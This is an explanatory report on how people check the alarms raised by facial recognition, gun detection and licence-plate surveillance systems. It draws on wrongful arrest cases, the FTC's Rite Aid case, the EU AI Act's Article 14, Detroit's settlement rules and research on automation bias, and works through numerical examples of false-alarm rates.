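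In at least seven cases, a witness seemed to confirm the match by choosing the innocent person from a set of photographs. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* explains the problem, citing Dillon's lawsuit. The software selects people who look like the culprit, so the innocent person will probably resemble the culprit more than the others in the lineup do. The witness's choice therefore adds little evidence.

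In St. Louis, the witness had a brain injury and told police that he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man, but after a detective prompted him, he chose Christopher Gatlin, whom the software had suggested. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. His picture was in the database because of earlier arrests, one on a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. An arrest that doesn't end in a conviction can thus expose someone to false matches for years.

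### Six months in jail for Angela Lipps

In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away, where police suspected her of stealing from banks. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* gives her account of what went wrong, which no court has yet tested.

According to Lipps's complaint, a Fargo detective used a facial recognition result to get the warrant without looking for supporting evidence. The neighboring West Fargo police licensed the software from Clearview AI. Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota and didn't look like the woman in the surveillance video. No bank employee had identified her, and no transaction connected her with the thefts. Both West Fargo policy and state policy forbid officers to rely on a face match alone.

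Lipps spent six months in jail, where she says staff withheld her medication and dentures. By the time she got out, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings, and she says she still fears that armed agents will come for her again. The police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition.

The police could have asked where Lipps was on the days of the thefts, which would have taken far less time than the six months she spent in jail. Asking would also have carried little risk, because the thefts were over and the police didn't need to stop anyone before they disappeared into a crowd. If her account is right, the police could have avoided nearly all the harm without reducing their chance of catching the thief.

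Sometimes officers don't know that they are relying on software. In a similar case in Maryland, somebody on an email list for investigators ran a suspect's picture through facial recognition and got the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator told police in one county about the software but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail. The detectives in those two counties had less reason to question the doubtful match because it was presented to them as an ordinary identification.

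In Dillon's case, the police report gave the match a confidence of 93%. Like the drill's score of 0.86, that figure isn't a probability of guilt. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) explains that police searched with grainy photos an officer had taken of a screen showing security video at a McDonald's. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. Police also had license plate reader results that showed no sign of his vehicles in the town. According to his complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, strangers still ask him about the accusation that he tried to lure a child.

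### Which neighborhoods got Rite Aid's false alarms

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. The FTC alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Its watchlist contained tens of thousands of entries, many with poor-quality pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When the system found a match, it alerted the store's staff.

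The reviewers were shop workers, and the FTC says Rite Aid failed to train them adequately or test the system's accuracy. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes accusing them in front of their families. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, staff called the police about a black customer, although the person on the watchlist was a white woman with blonde hair, a difference they should have noticed by comparing the two pictures.

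Rite Aid's facial recognition system raised thousands of false alarms. Over five days, it matched a single watchlist entry more than 900 times, to people in over 130 stores across the country. Nobody could have visited all those stores in that time, so Rite Aid could have discovered these errors without comparing any faces.

According to the FTC, false alarms were more likely in Rite Aid stores in mostly black or Asian areas than in mostly white ones. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have it.

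Inequalities like these multiply. Suppose members of one group are six times as likely as other people to pass a camera, the software wrongly flags them 1.5 times as often per pass, and reviewers approve 1.5 times as large a share of the false alarms about them. They would then experience 13.5 times as many mistaken responses per person. If the software were equally accurate for everyone, they would still experience nine times as many. This is one reason a fair result in a laboratory test, such as the National Physical Laboratory's at higher thresholds, doesn't guarantee fair treatment on the street.

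The known wrongful arrests have also fallen disproportionately on black people. Seven of the eight people in The Washington Post's investigation were black, as were most of those on the ACLU's longer list. Biased software could explain this, but so could the disproportionate number of black people in mugshot databases.

Rite Aid settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. It disputed the allegations, saying it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and stopped using it before the FTC's investigation began.

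### Stops for suspicious travel

A false face match can be disproved because the person is either on the watchlist or not, but an alarm about travel patterns is much harder to refute.

In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) describe how the US Border Patrol searches license plate records for unusual journeys. An algorithm flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they went and which road they took. The agency chooses its own criteria, which have included driving on back roads, renting a car and making short trips to the border region. Agents look at flagged journeys and may pass a tip to local police, who find a traffic violation to use as a reason for stopping the car.

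Schott, who sells oilfield equipment, had driven from Houston to a town about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight and driven home. A deputy in Bexar County, Texas, stopped him, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. Deputies searched his truck and found nothing. In September 2026, a jury found the county liable and awarded him $76, one dollar for each minute of the stop, according to Police1's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*. His lawyers say the county had done the same to thousands of drivers over four years.

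Stanley's ACLU article *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over* (2026) reports that an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025. He accused her of staying in the left lane too long, but later told her that her travel patterns were suspicious. She says he thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans because he had no camera records of her there, until a pamphlet from a whiskey museum reassured him. The account is hers alone, and she can't be sure which agency he worked for.

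These alarms are hard to prove false because they are usually right in a narrow sense. Schott really had made a quick trip toward the border. The error lies in inferring a crime from the journey, and an empty truck doesn't refute that inference. Even a gap in the camera network counted against Knowles.

An innocent explanation may not end the suspicion either. In February 2025, police in Texas stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small delivery company, at the Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him, but the employer estimates that clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

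Officers also conceal the reason for such stops. If an officer reports only a lane violation, nobody will record that a travel alarm led to a search that found nothing, and the driver won't know there was an alarm to challenge. The only evidence about the PPV is therefore anecdotal. A former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of his program's stops found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. An official from another region knew of no successes from travel patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's truck said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which suggests a PPV of about 10%.

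Even a pattern that fits smugglers well is weak evidence if it also fits many other people. Suppose half of all smugglers and a tenth of other drivers make short trips to the border, and one driver in 1,000 is a smuggler. A driver who makes such a trip has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a smuggler. *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Stanley's warning that these systems will catch "far more innocent people than actual wrongdoers". The warning is therefore plausible, although nobody has published the figures needed to confirm it.

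### Do the threats averted justify the harm?

Supporters argue that preventing serious crimes justifies a few mistaken stops. That depends on how many crimes a system prevents, which is often disputed. Salon's *AI is automating injustice in American policing* reports that SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, credits it with saving about 85 lives a year, citing an analysis by the University of Chicago Crime Lab. A 2021 study in the Journal of Urban Health found no significant reduction in gun deaths in areas that used it. Both could be right, because 85 lives spread over many cities may be too few for such a study to detect. Saving that many lives would justify many wasted police trips, but not necessarily every search that results from one.

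Supporters can also point out that police arrested innocent people long before they had this software. The Washington Post cites a registry in which 986 exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved mistaken witnesses. If face searches replaced unreliable witnesses, they could reduce wrongful arrests even while causing some. But in at least seven of the known cases, the face search led a witness to make a mistake.

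This defense also assumes that protecting innocent people means letting some criminals go. That is often true of a live alarm, when the reviewer has only seconds to decide. But in the wrongful arrests, police had weeks or months, and a check that cleared the innocent person would have kept the investigation open. In Parks's case, The Washington Post found no sign that police ever charged the man whose DNA and fingerprints matched, so the wrongful arrest may have protected the robber.

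Some people object to a search even when it succeeds. A deputy in Tulsa, Oklahoma, looked up a month of a driver's movements in license plate databases, stopped her and eventually found 91 pounds of methamphetamine. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that the evidence was inadmissible. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that the judge acknowledged the technology's "remarkable benefits" but thought the loss of privacy too great. Police1's *When a license plate search becomes a tracking search* adds that, in the court's view, the driver's rental car, nervousness and unusual travel plans didn't sufficiently distinguish her from innocent travelers. A rule that allowed the search because of what it found would also have to allow searches of everyone who looked equally suspicious but had nothing.

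### Who should choose the threshold?

If everyone were equally likely to be a victim of crime and equally likely to be wrongly stopped, people could choose an alarm threshold much as they choose an insurance policy. The choice is harder when one group gets most of the protection and another group is subjected to most of the wrongful stops.

Suppose cameras in a city of a million people prevent ten serious assaults a year, spread evenly over the population, but cause 200 mistaken stops, all in a district of 100,000. The city as a whole has 20 mistaken stops for each assault prevented. But the district's residents get only a tenth of the protection, or one assault prevented a year, and all 200 stops. The other 900,000 people get the rest of the protection without any mistaken stops, and they could easily outvote the district in favor of an even lower alert threshold.

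The result could be different if the district also has most of the assaults. Its residents might then want the cameras more than anyone else does, so it would be wrong to assume they object. This is a reason to ask them, and to tell them how many mistaken stops to expect on their own streets, instead of relying on citywide opinion. Surveys like the one in Finland, where people accepted large numbers of false alarms, don't settle whether those alarms are acceptable unless the respondents expect to be among those flagged.

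Vendors and police departments are poorly placed to choose a false-positive rate on their own because, like reviewers, they bear little of the harm of a false alarm. The Cato Institute article *Seventy-Six Minutes and a Dog That Creates Probable Cause* argues that juries should have a larger role because they let ordinary local people hold officials to account. Schott's trial partly supports this, since his lawsuit exposed a practice the county had not disclosed. But a jury hears about one stop, years later, and only if the driver finds out enough to sue. It can punish reckless use of alarms, but it is in no position to choose the rate.

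Paying people for mistaken stops would make those who choose the threshold bear some of the cost, even if nobody can agree on who should choose it. The amount matters, because a police chief would notice a payment like the $300,000 that Detroit and Woodbridge, New Jersey, each paid to settle a wrongful arrest. Schott had asked for only $76, or a dollar a minute. At that rate, a county could search a thousand innocent drivers for as long as it searched him and owe $76,000 in total.

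## What would make the human check more reliable, and what does the law require?

Compensation for a mistaken stop comes only after the harm, but some rules try to prevent the mistake by prescribing how people must check the system's output. The European Union has adopted such a rule for a class of systems, and Detroit accepted stricter ones for its police after a wrongful arrest.

### What the EU's AI Act expects of a reviewer

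Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The left-hand column lists what the overseers must be able to do, and the right-hand column suggests what this could mean for an operator who checks face alerts:

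| Required ability | Possible meaning for a face operator |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | Know how often alerts are wrong, and notice when one camera starts raising far more of them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that the word "match" is no extra evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.64 isn't a 64% chance of a match |
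| Disregard or reverse the output | Dismiss a match without asking anyone's permission |
| Interrupt the system | Switch off a faulty camera's alerts |

These requirements are sensible and make good oversight possible, but they don't guarantee it. The article doesn't specify what share of false alerts the overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

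The law's effect therefore depends largely on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A company could probably pass a checklist by providing an override button and a page about automation bias in the manual, but an experiment would require its operators to recognize false matches.

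### When two people have to agree

Article 14 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't cover gun detectors or license plate readers, because they don't identify people by their bodies.

According to an explanatory passage in the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organization, and one of them may be the system's operator. The rule can therefore mean adding just one colleague. How much this helps depends on how regulators interpret "separately", because a second operator who knows that the first has approved a match may simply agree.

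The rule could still prevent some mistakes. In the London trials, officers sometimes set off after a passer-by while their colleagues in the van were still discussing the match. Article 14 would forbid this if it applied in Britain.

However, the two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception seems to require a basis in law, so a police force couldn't waive the rule just because it was short of staff. But the article doesn't define "disproportionate", and the authorities that may be exempt are the ones that can arrest or deport people. The five abilities in the table remain mandatory for exempt authorities.

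None of this applies to this group of systems until December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, because the 2026 amendments postponed the starting date. The amendments also exempt high-risk systems already in use by then, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A police force that installs cameras in November 2027 could therefore use them for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies, and a private company with an unchanged system might never have to comply.

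### Detroit's rules for arrests after a face search

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match. He settled his lawsuit in 2024 (ABC News, *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan included the agreement in its *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) and can enforce it until June 2028.

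Detroit police may now run face searches only on still pictures, which rules out live facial recognition, and only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. The theft Williams was accused of isn't on the list. If an examiner finds a possible match, another examiner and a supervisor must agree to it.

Detectives then need other reliable evidence before they can put the person in a lineup. The match and a witness's identification together aren't enough for an arrest. Two commanders must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. An officer who breaks the policy can be dismissed, which gives reviewers a personal reason to be careful about false matches.

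The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls a lineup that follows a face search "rigged". An invented example shows how little such a lineup can add. Suppose a search has a one in four chance of having found the right person, and a witness would pick out the culprit 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that the suspect is the culprit rises only to 33%. If phone records would instead place the culprit near the crime 90% of the time and an innocent lookalike only 5% of the time, records that place the suspect there raise the chance from one in four to about 86%.

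The examiners must also report how many other photographs of the same person the software searched but did not return as matches. This is useful because if a man has six mugshots on file and the software picked only one, the resemblance may come from the lighting or angle of that picture.

More approvals alone would probably not have been enough. The police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy requiring three independent approvals. Yet they announced further rules in August 2023, after Porcha Woodruff said she had been wrongly charged with carjacking.

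The department has since used the technology much less. Deadline Detroit's *Detroit Police Department's use of facial recognition dramatically down* reports 28 searches in 2024, and Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports nine in 2025. Nine is 91% fewer than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. Fewer searches mean fewer chances for a false match, but these counts don't show whether examiners have become better at rejecting false matches, or whether some violent crimes remain unsolved because nobody ran a search.

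The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches between 2017 and 2023. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, the police had to tell the prosecutor. Williams's lawyer, Phil Mayor, told ABC News that people charged on such evidence often face pressure to plead guilty. A police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit, a local news site, that the audit was complete.

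### Do oversight rules protect people?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules like Article 14 can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The weakest restrict decisions made solely by a machine, while the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. A Washington State law, for example, requires this for important decisions based on facial recognition.

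Green first objects that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the kinds of oversight these policies ask of them. People overlook wrong outputs and override correct ones, and training has had inconsistent effects. He therefore also objects that if an ineffective check makes a faulty system look safe, agencies will adopt systems they should have rejected, and vendors and managers can blame the operator when something goes wrong.

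The second objection applies to some of the companies that sell threat detectors. ZeroEyes' claim that human verification eliminates all false positives could persuade a school to accept software that produces many of them. The first objection seems too broad for alarms about objects. Many of Green's examples are predictions that a judge can't check in advance, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. When software flags an object, a reviewer can often watch a few more seconds of video to see whether a student is holding a drill. The X-ray inspectors in China removed nine tenths of the machine's false alarms. Green's argument is stronger for alarms about travel patterns or students' intentions, where the reviewer often has nothing definite to check.

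He proposes that agencies justify in writing why they need an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, because a passer-by can't test a police force's operators. An agency could collect the evidence in a silent trial, in which reviewers judge real alarms but nobody acts on them. Public approval is a less certain safeguard, since a majority may accept mistaken stops that mostly affect other people.

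Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more optimistic. They describe the research as mixed, pointing to studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, and ask what such operators need. They identify four conditions, and earlier cases show how each can fail:

| Condition | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change what happens | Baltimore County's reviewers canceled the Kenwood alarm, but the police came anyway |
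| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation | Two pictures couldn't tell an operator that Shaun Thompson was the wanted man's brother |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | People who watched several cameras for two hours missed many of the rare threats |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | A reviewer who answers only for missed guns may approve doubtful alarms |

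Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. By the same reasoning, an agency shouldn't blame a reviewer who lacked the power to stop the police or the information to recognize the mistake. This partly answers Green's worry about scapegoats.

The conditions can help identify why a check fails, but they don't show that an agency can meet them with the staff and time it has. Green is right that a test is needed to establish that.

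### Changing which alarms reach the reviewer

Raising the threshold is the best-supported remedy for false face matches, with evidence from the National Physical Laboratory's test and the Metropolitan Police's recent results. But it makes the system miss more wanted people, and it doesn't improve the operators' judgment.

An adaptive threshold changes with the circumstances. Suppose the threshold in the example of a million passers-by is right for 50 wanted people, and one day there are 500. Under the same bell-curve model, the best threshold falls by ln 10 divided by the d′ of 4.4, or about half a standard deviation. Lowering it raises the hit rate from 90% to 96%, but also raises false alarms from about 1,000 to 5,200. Over an eight-hour day, there would be about 700 alarms an hour in total. One operator can check about 170 an hour, so the force would need at least five operators to benefit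 fully from the change.

Zhou and Liao (2023), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, propose adapting the alarm threshold to the person. They recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers as they looked at 120 pictures of building sites, half of which showed hazards. They divided the workers into three performance levels and trained software to recognize each level from the brain signals. Their proposed system would lower the threshold when the brain signals suggested that a worker couldn't recognize a hazard.

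The workers received no alarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a system would help. More alarms might help someone who is searching a scene by eye, but they could overwhelm a reviewer who is already struggling to check them. Flock's plan for Oakland, which would turn on stolen-car alerts only when officers are less busy, is simpler and seems more promising for reviewers.

A second model can also screen camera alarms before a person sees them. If it examines several seconds of video instead of one frame, it may catch mistakes that the first model can't. The lawyer for the Kenwood students says Baltimore County has 12 false gun alarms a day. A second model that rejected 90% of them would leave about one a day for the reviewers.

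But reviewers would never see a real gun that the second model dismissed. If the first model detects 90% of guns and the second passes 95% of those, only 85.5% reach a reviewer. A vendor's figure for the false alarms its model removes is therefore of little use unless the vendor also measures how many real guns the model dismisses. The benefit is plausible but unproven without an independent test of both, which a school district could do by running the second model on a year of stored alarms and on videos of staged guns.

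The evidence for some other filters also comes only from vendors. ZeroEyes has provided no independent test of its claim about human verification. Flock hasn't said how many false alerts it prevents by withholding alerts when a plate read is uncertain.

### Would graded alarms help?

An alarm could show the reviewer how uncertain a match is instead of just labelling it a "match". In Mueller's experiment, similarity scores affected people's confidence but didn't make them clearly more accurate than a plain decision did. Zhou and Liao cite a 2021 study in which several alarm levels improved people's experience of working with a machine, though that isn't the same as improving their decisions.

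Raw scores may be the wrong thing to show operators, because people can't easily tell what a difference in score means. In the London trials at Soho and Romford, police stopped 11 people after alerts scoring 0.60 or less, and only two were correctly matched. They stopped six people after higher-scoring alerts, and all six were correctly matched. An operator might have understood "about one in five alerts like this is correct" much better than a score of 0.57. A force would need far more than 17 stops to calculate such figures reliably, and would have to update them whenever the software or watchlist changed.

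Sterz and colleagues describe a related method called conformal prediction. The machine produces a set of possible answers that has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the machine uses it without human review. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has improved accuracy in some tasks.

But the guarantee can be almost meaningless for rare threats. If one frame in 10,000 shows a gun, a program that labels every frame "no gun" is right 99.99% of the time and never sends a frame to a person. To be useful, the guarantee would have to apply separately to frames with guns.

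### Changing how the reviewer decides

Hügli and colleagues call for clear instructions when fewer than half of alarms are correct (a PPV below 0.5). They base this on how often screeners ignored alarms, which doesn't show that instructions solve the problem. Sterchi's experiment shows that instructions can change decisions, but the screeners who became stricter also rejected many more harmless bags.

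Instructions are therefore a good way to tell reviewers which mistake to avoid, but a poor substitute for clearer pictures or more skill. An airport can reasonably tell screeners to search every flagged bag when the PPV is 5%, while a police force may want strong confirmation before an armed stop even when it is 60%, so a PPV of 50% is not a natural dividing line.

Another remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Hua's participants did this, and some still gave up correct answers when the system disagreed. Since all of them judged first, the experiment can't show whether this order is better than seeing the machine's answer first. Howard's finding that labels shift people's judgments is a reason to try having reviewers judge first.

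Hiding the machine's judgment from the reviewer is difficult with alarms, because a reviewer who receives a picture knows that the machine has flagged it. An agency could mix in unflagged pictures, remove the box around the suspicious object and ask what the person is holding. Adding one unflagged picture for every alarm would double the number of pictures to check, which may be manageable for a school district with a dozen alarms a day but not for a busy monitoring center. For face recognition, the reviewer could choose among several people on the watchlist instead of judging one proposed match. The alternatives would have to be the next-closest matches, or the machine's choice would stand out, as a suspect does in a lineup of people who don't look like him.

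Airports already test screeners by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray scans of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that this makes threats seem less rare and gives screeners frequent feedback. At many airports, EU rules bar screeners who detect too few of these images from returning to work until they have retrained and passed a test.

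The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from one airport, where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats on average. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. If screeners learn to spot bad editing, their scores will exaggerate how well they detect real weapons. The researchers still think the method serves its purpose, but they measured how realistic the images were, not whether projecting them makes screeners better at finding real threats.

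Test images could also help people who review gun or face alarms, but the tests should include harmless lookalikes. The airport score counts only detected threats, so a screener could improve it by rejecting more harmless bags. And if a school's reviewers saw a staged gun every day, they might begin to expect guns and approve more false alarms. The software must also stop test alarms from leaving the reviewer's screen, or the police might respond to a gun that doesn't exist.

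### Evidence from elsewhere and a cancellation that holds

Individual cases strongly support Detroit's requirement of independent evidence. In most of the known wrongful arrests after face searches, checking the suspect's whereabouts or appearance would have raised serious doubts. No controlled study has compared police departments with and without such a rule, but the reasoning is sound because independent evidence doesn't rely on the picture used in the search.

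Finding further evidence is harder with a live alarm. Police can still look up a plate in the current database while following a car, and a school can call the teacher whose student is carrying a prop. But a passer-by flagged by a face camera may be gone before anyone can check further, so officers have to ask the person. The best protection is then a brief, polite stop that ends as soon as a passport or bank card makes the match implausible.

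The case for a binding cancellation rests mainly on one incident, at Kenwood. If the system had notified only the reviewers until they decided, the principal would have had no alarm to report. If staff need early warnings so they can lock doors, the cancellation should replace the picture on everyone's screen. Police dispatchers should also be able to see whether reviewers have already canceled the alarm that prompted a call.

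If the reviewers' cancellations are binding, their mistakes are more dangerous, because nobody else can correct a wrongly dismissed gun alarm. A cancellation should therefore be binding only for the picture they reviewed. A teacher who sees a gun in a student's hand must still be able to call the police immediately.

### What an agency has to record

To find out whether review works, an agency needs a record of every alarm, including those that reviewers dismiss or never open. For each alarm, it should store the picture, the score, the threshold, who reviewed it, how long they took and what they decided. It also has to record what happened afterwards, with "unconfirmed" as a separate outcome and not a type of success. If officers act on a canceled alarm, the record should show that too.

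The outcomes of approved alarms are enough to calculate the PPV after review, but not to estimate how many real threats the reviewers dismissed. Suppose reviewers approve 100 of 1,000 alarms, and 30 of those are true. If experts re-examine 90 of the 900 dismissed alarms, chosen at random, and find one true alarm, the best estimate is that reviewers dismissed ten true alarms in total. They would then have approved 75% of the true alarms and about 7% of the false ones. But because this estimate relies on a single case, the number of true alarms dismissed could be anywhere from one to about 54.

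A second look at the video can show whether an object was a gun, if the picture is clear enough, but it can't establish who a stranger was. To test how well operators check face matches, the agency needs seeded tests, in which it already knows the right answer. If the Metropolitan Police had inserted one known lookalike into each of the 295 deployments on their 2026 list, they would have had 295 chances to see whether operators catch a false match, compared with only 17 recorded cases from real alerts.

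The tests have to measure both kinds of error. In this invented example, two reviewers each judge many seeded alarms:

| | Real threats approved | Harmless cases approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 95% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Reviewer B | 80% | 8% | 2.2 |

Reviewers A and B are about equally good at telling threats from harmless cases, but A is more willing to approve an alarm. A test that counted only detected threats would therefore rank A far above B. Training B further in recognizing guns would not address this difference. The agency has to decide how many mistaken responses it will accept for each threat detected, and then tell both reviewers.

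Small tests can make a reviewer seem more reliable than they are. A reviewer who makes no mistakes on 60 harmless test alarms could still have an error rate of about 5%. Agencies should therefore combine test results from several months, and compare individual reviewers only when each has judged enough cases.

Even Detroit's detailed rules don't require the police's weekly or annual reports to include how many leads pointed to the wrong person, or how many false matches the examiners rejected. The weekly report must give the number of face searches, the crimes they were for, and how many produced a lead. The annual report must also cover lawsuits and the number of cases in which the technology helped.
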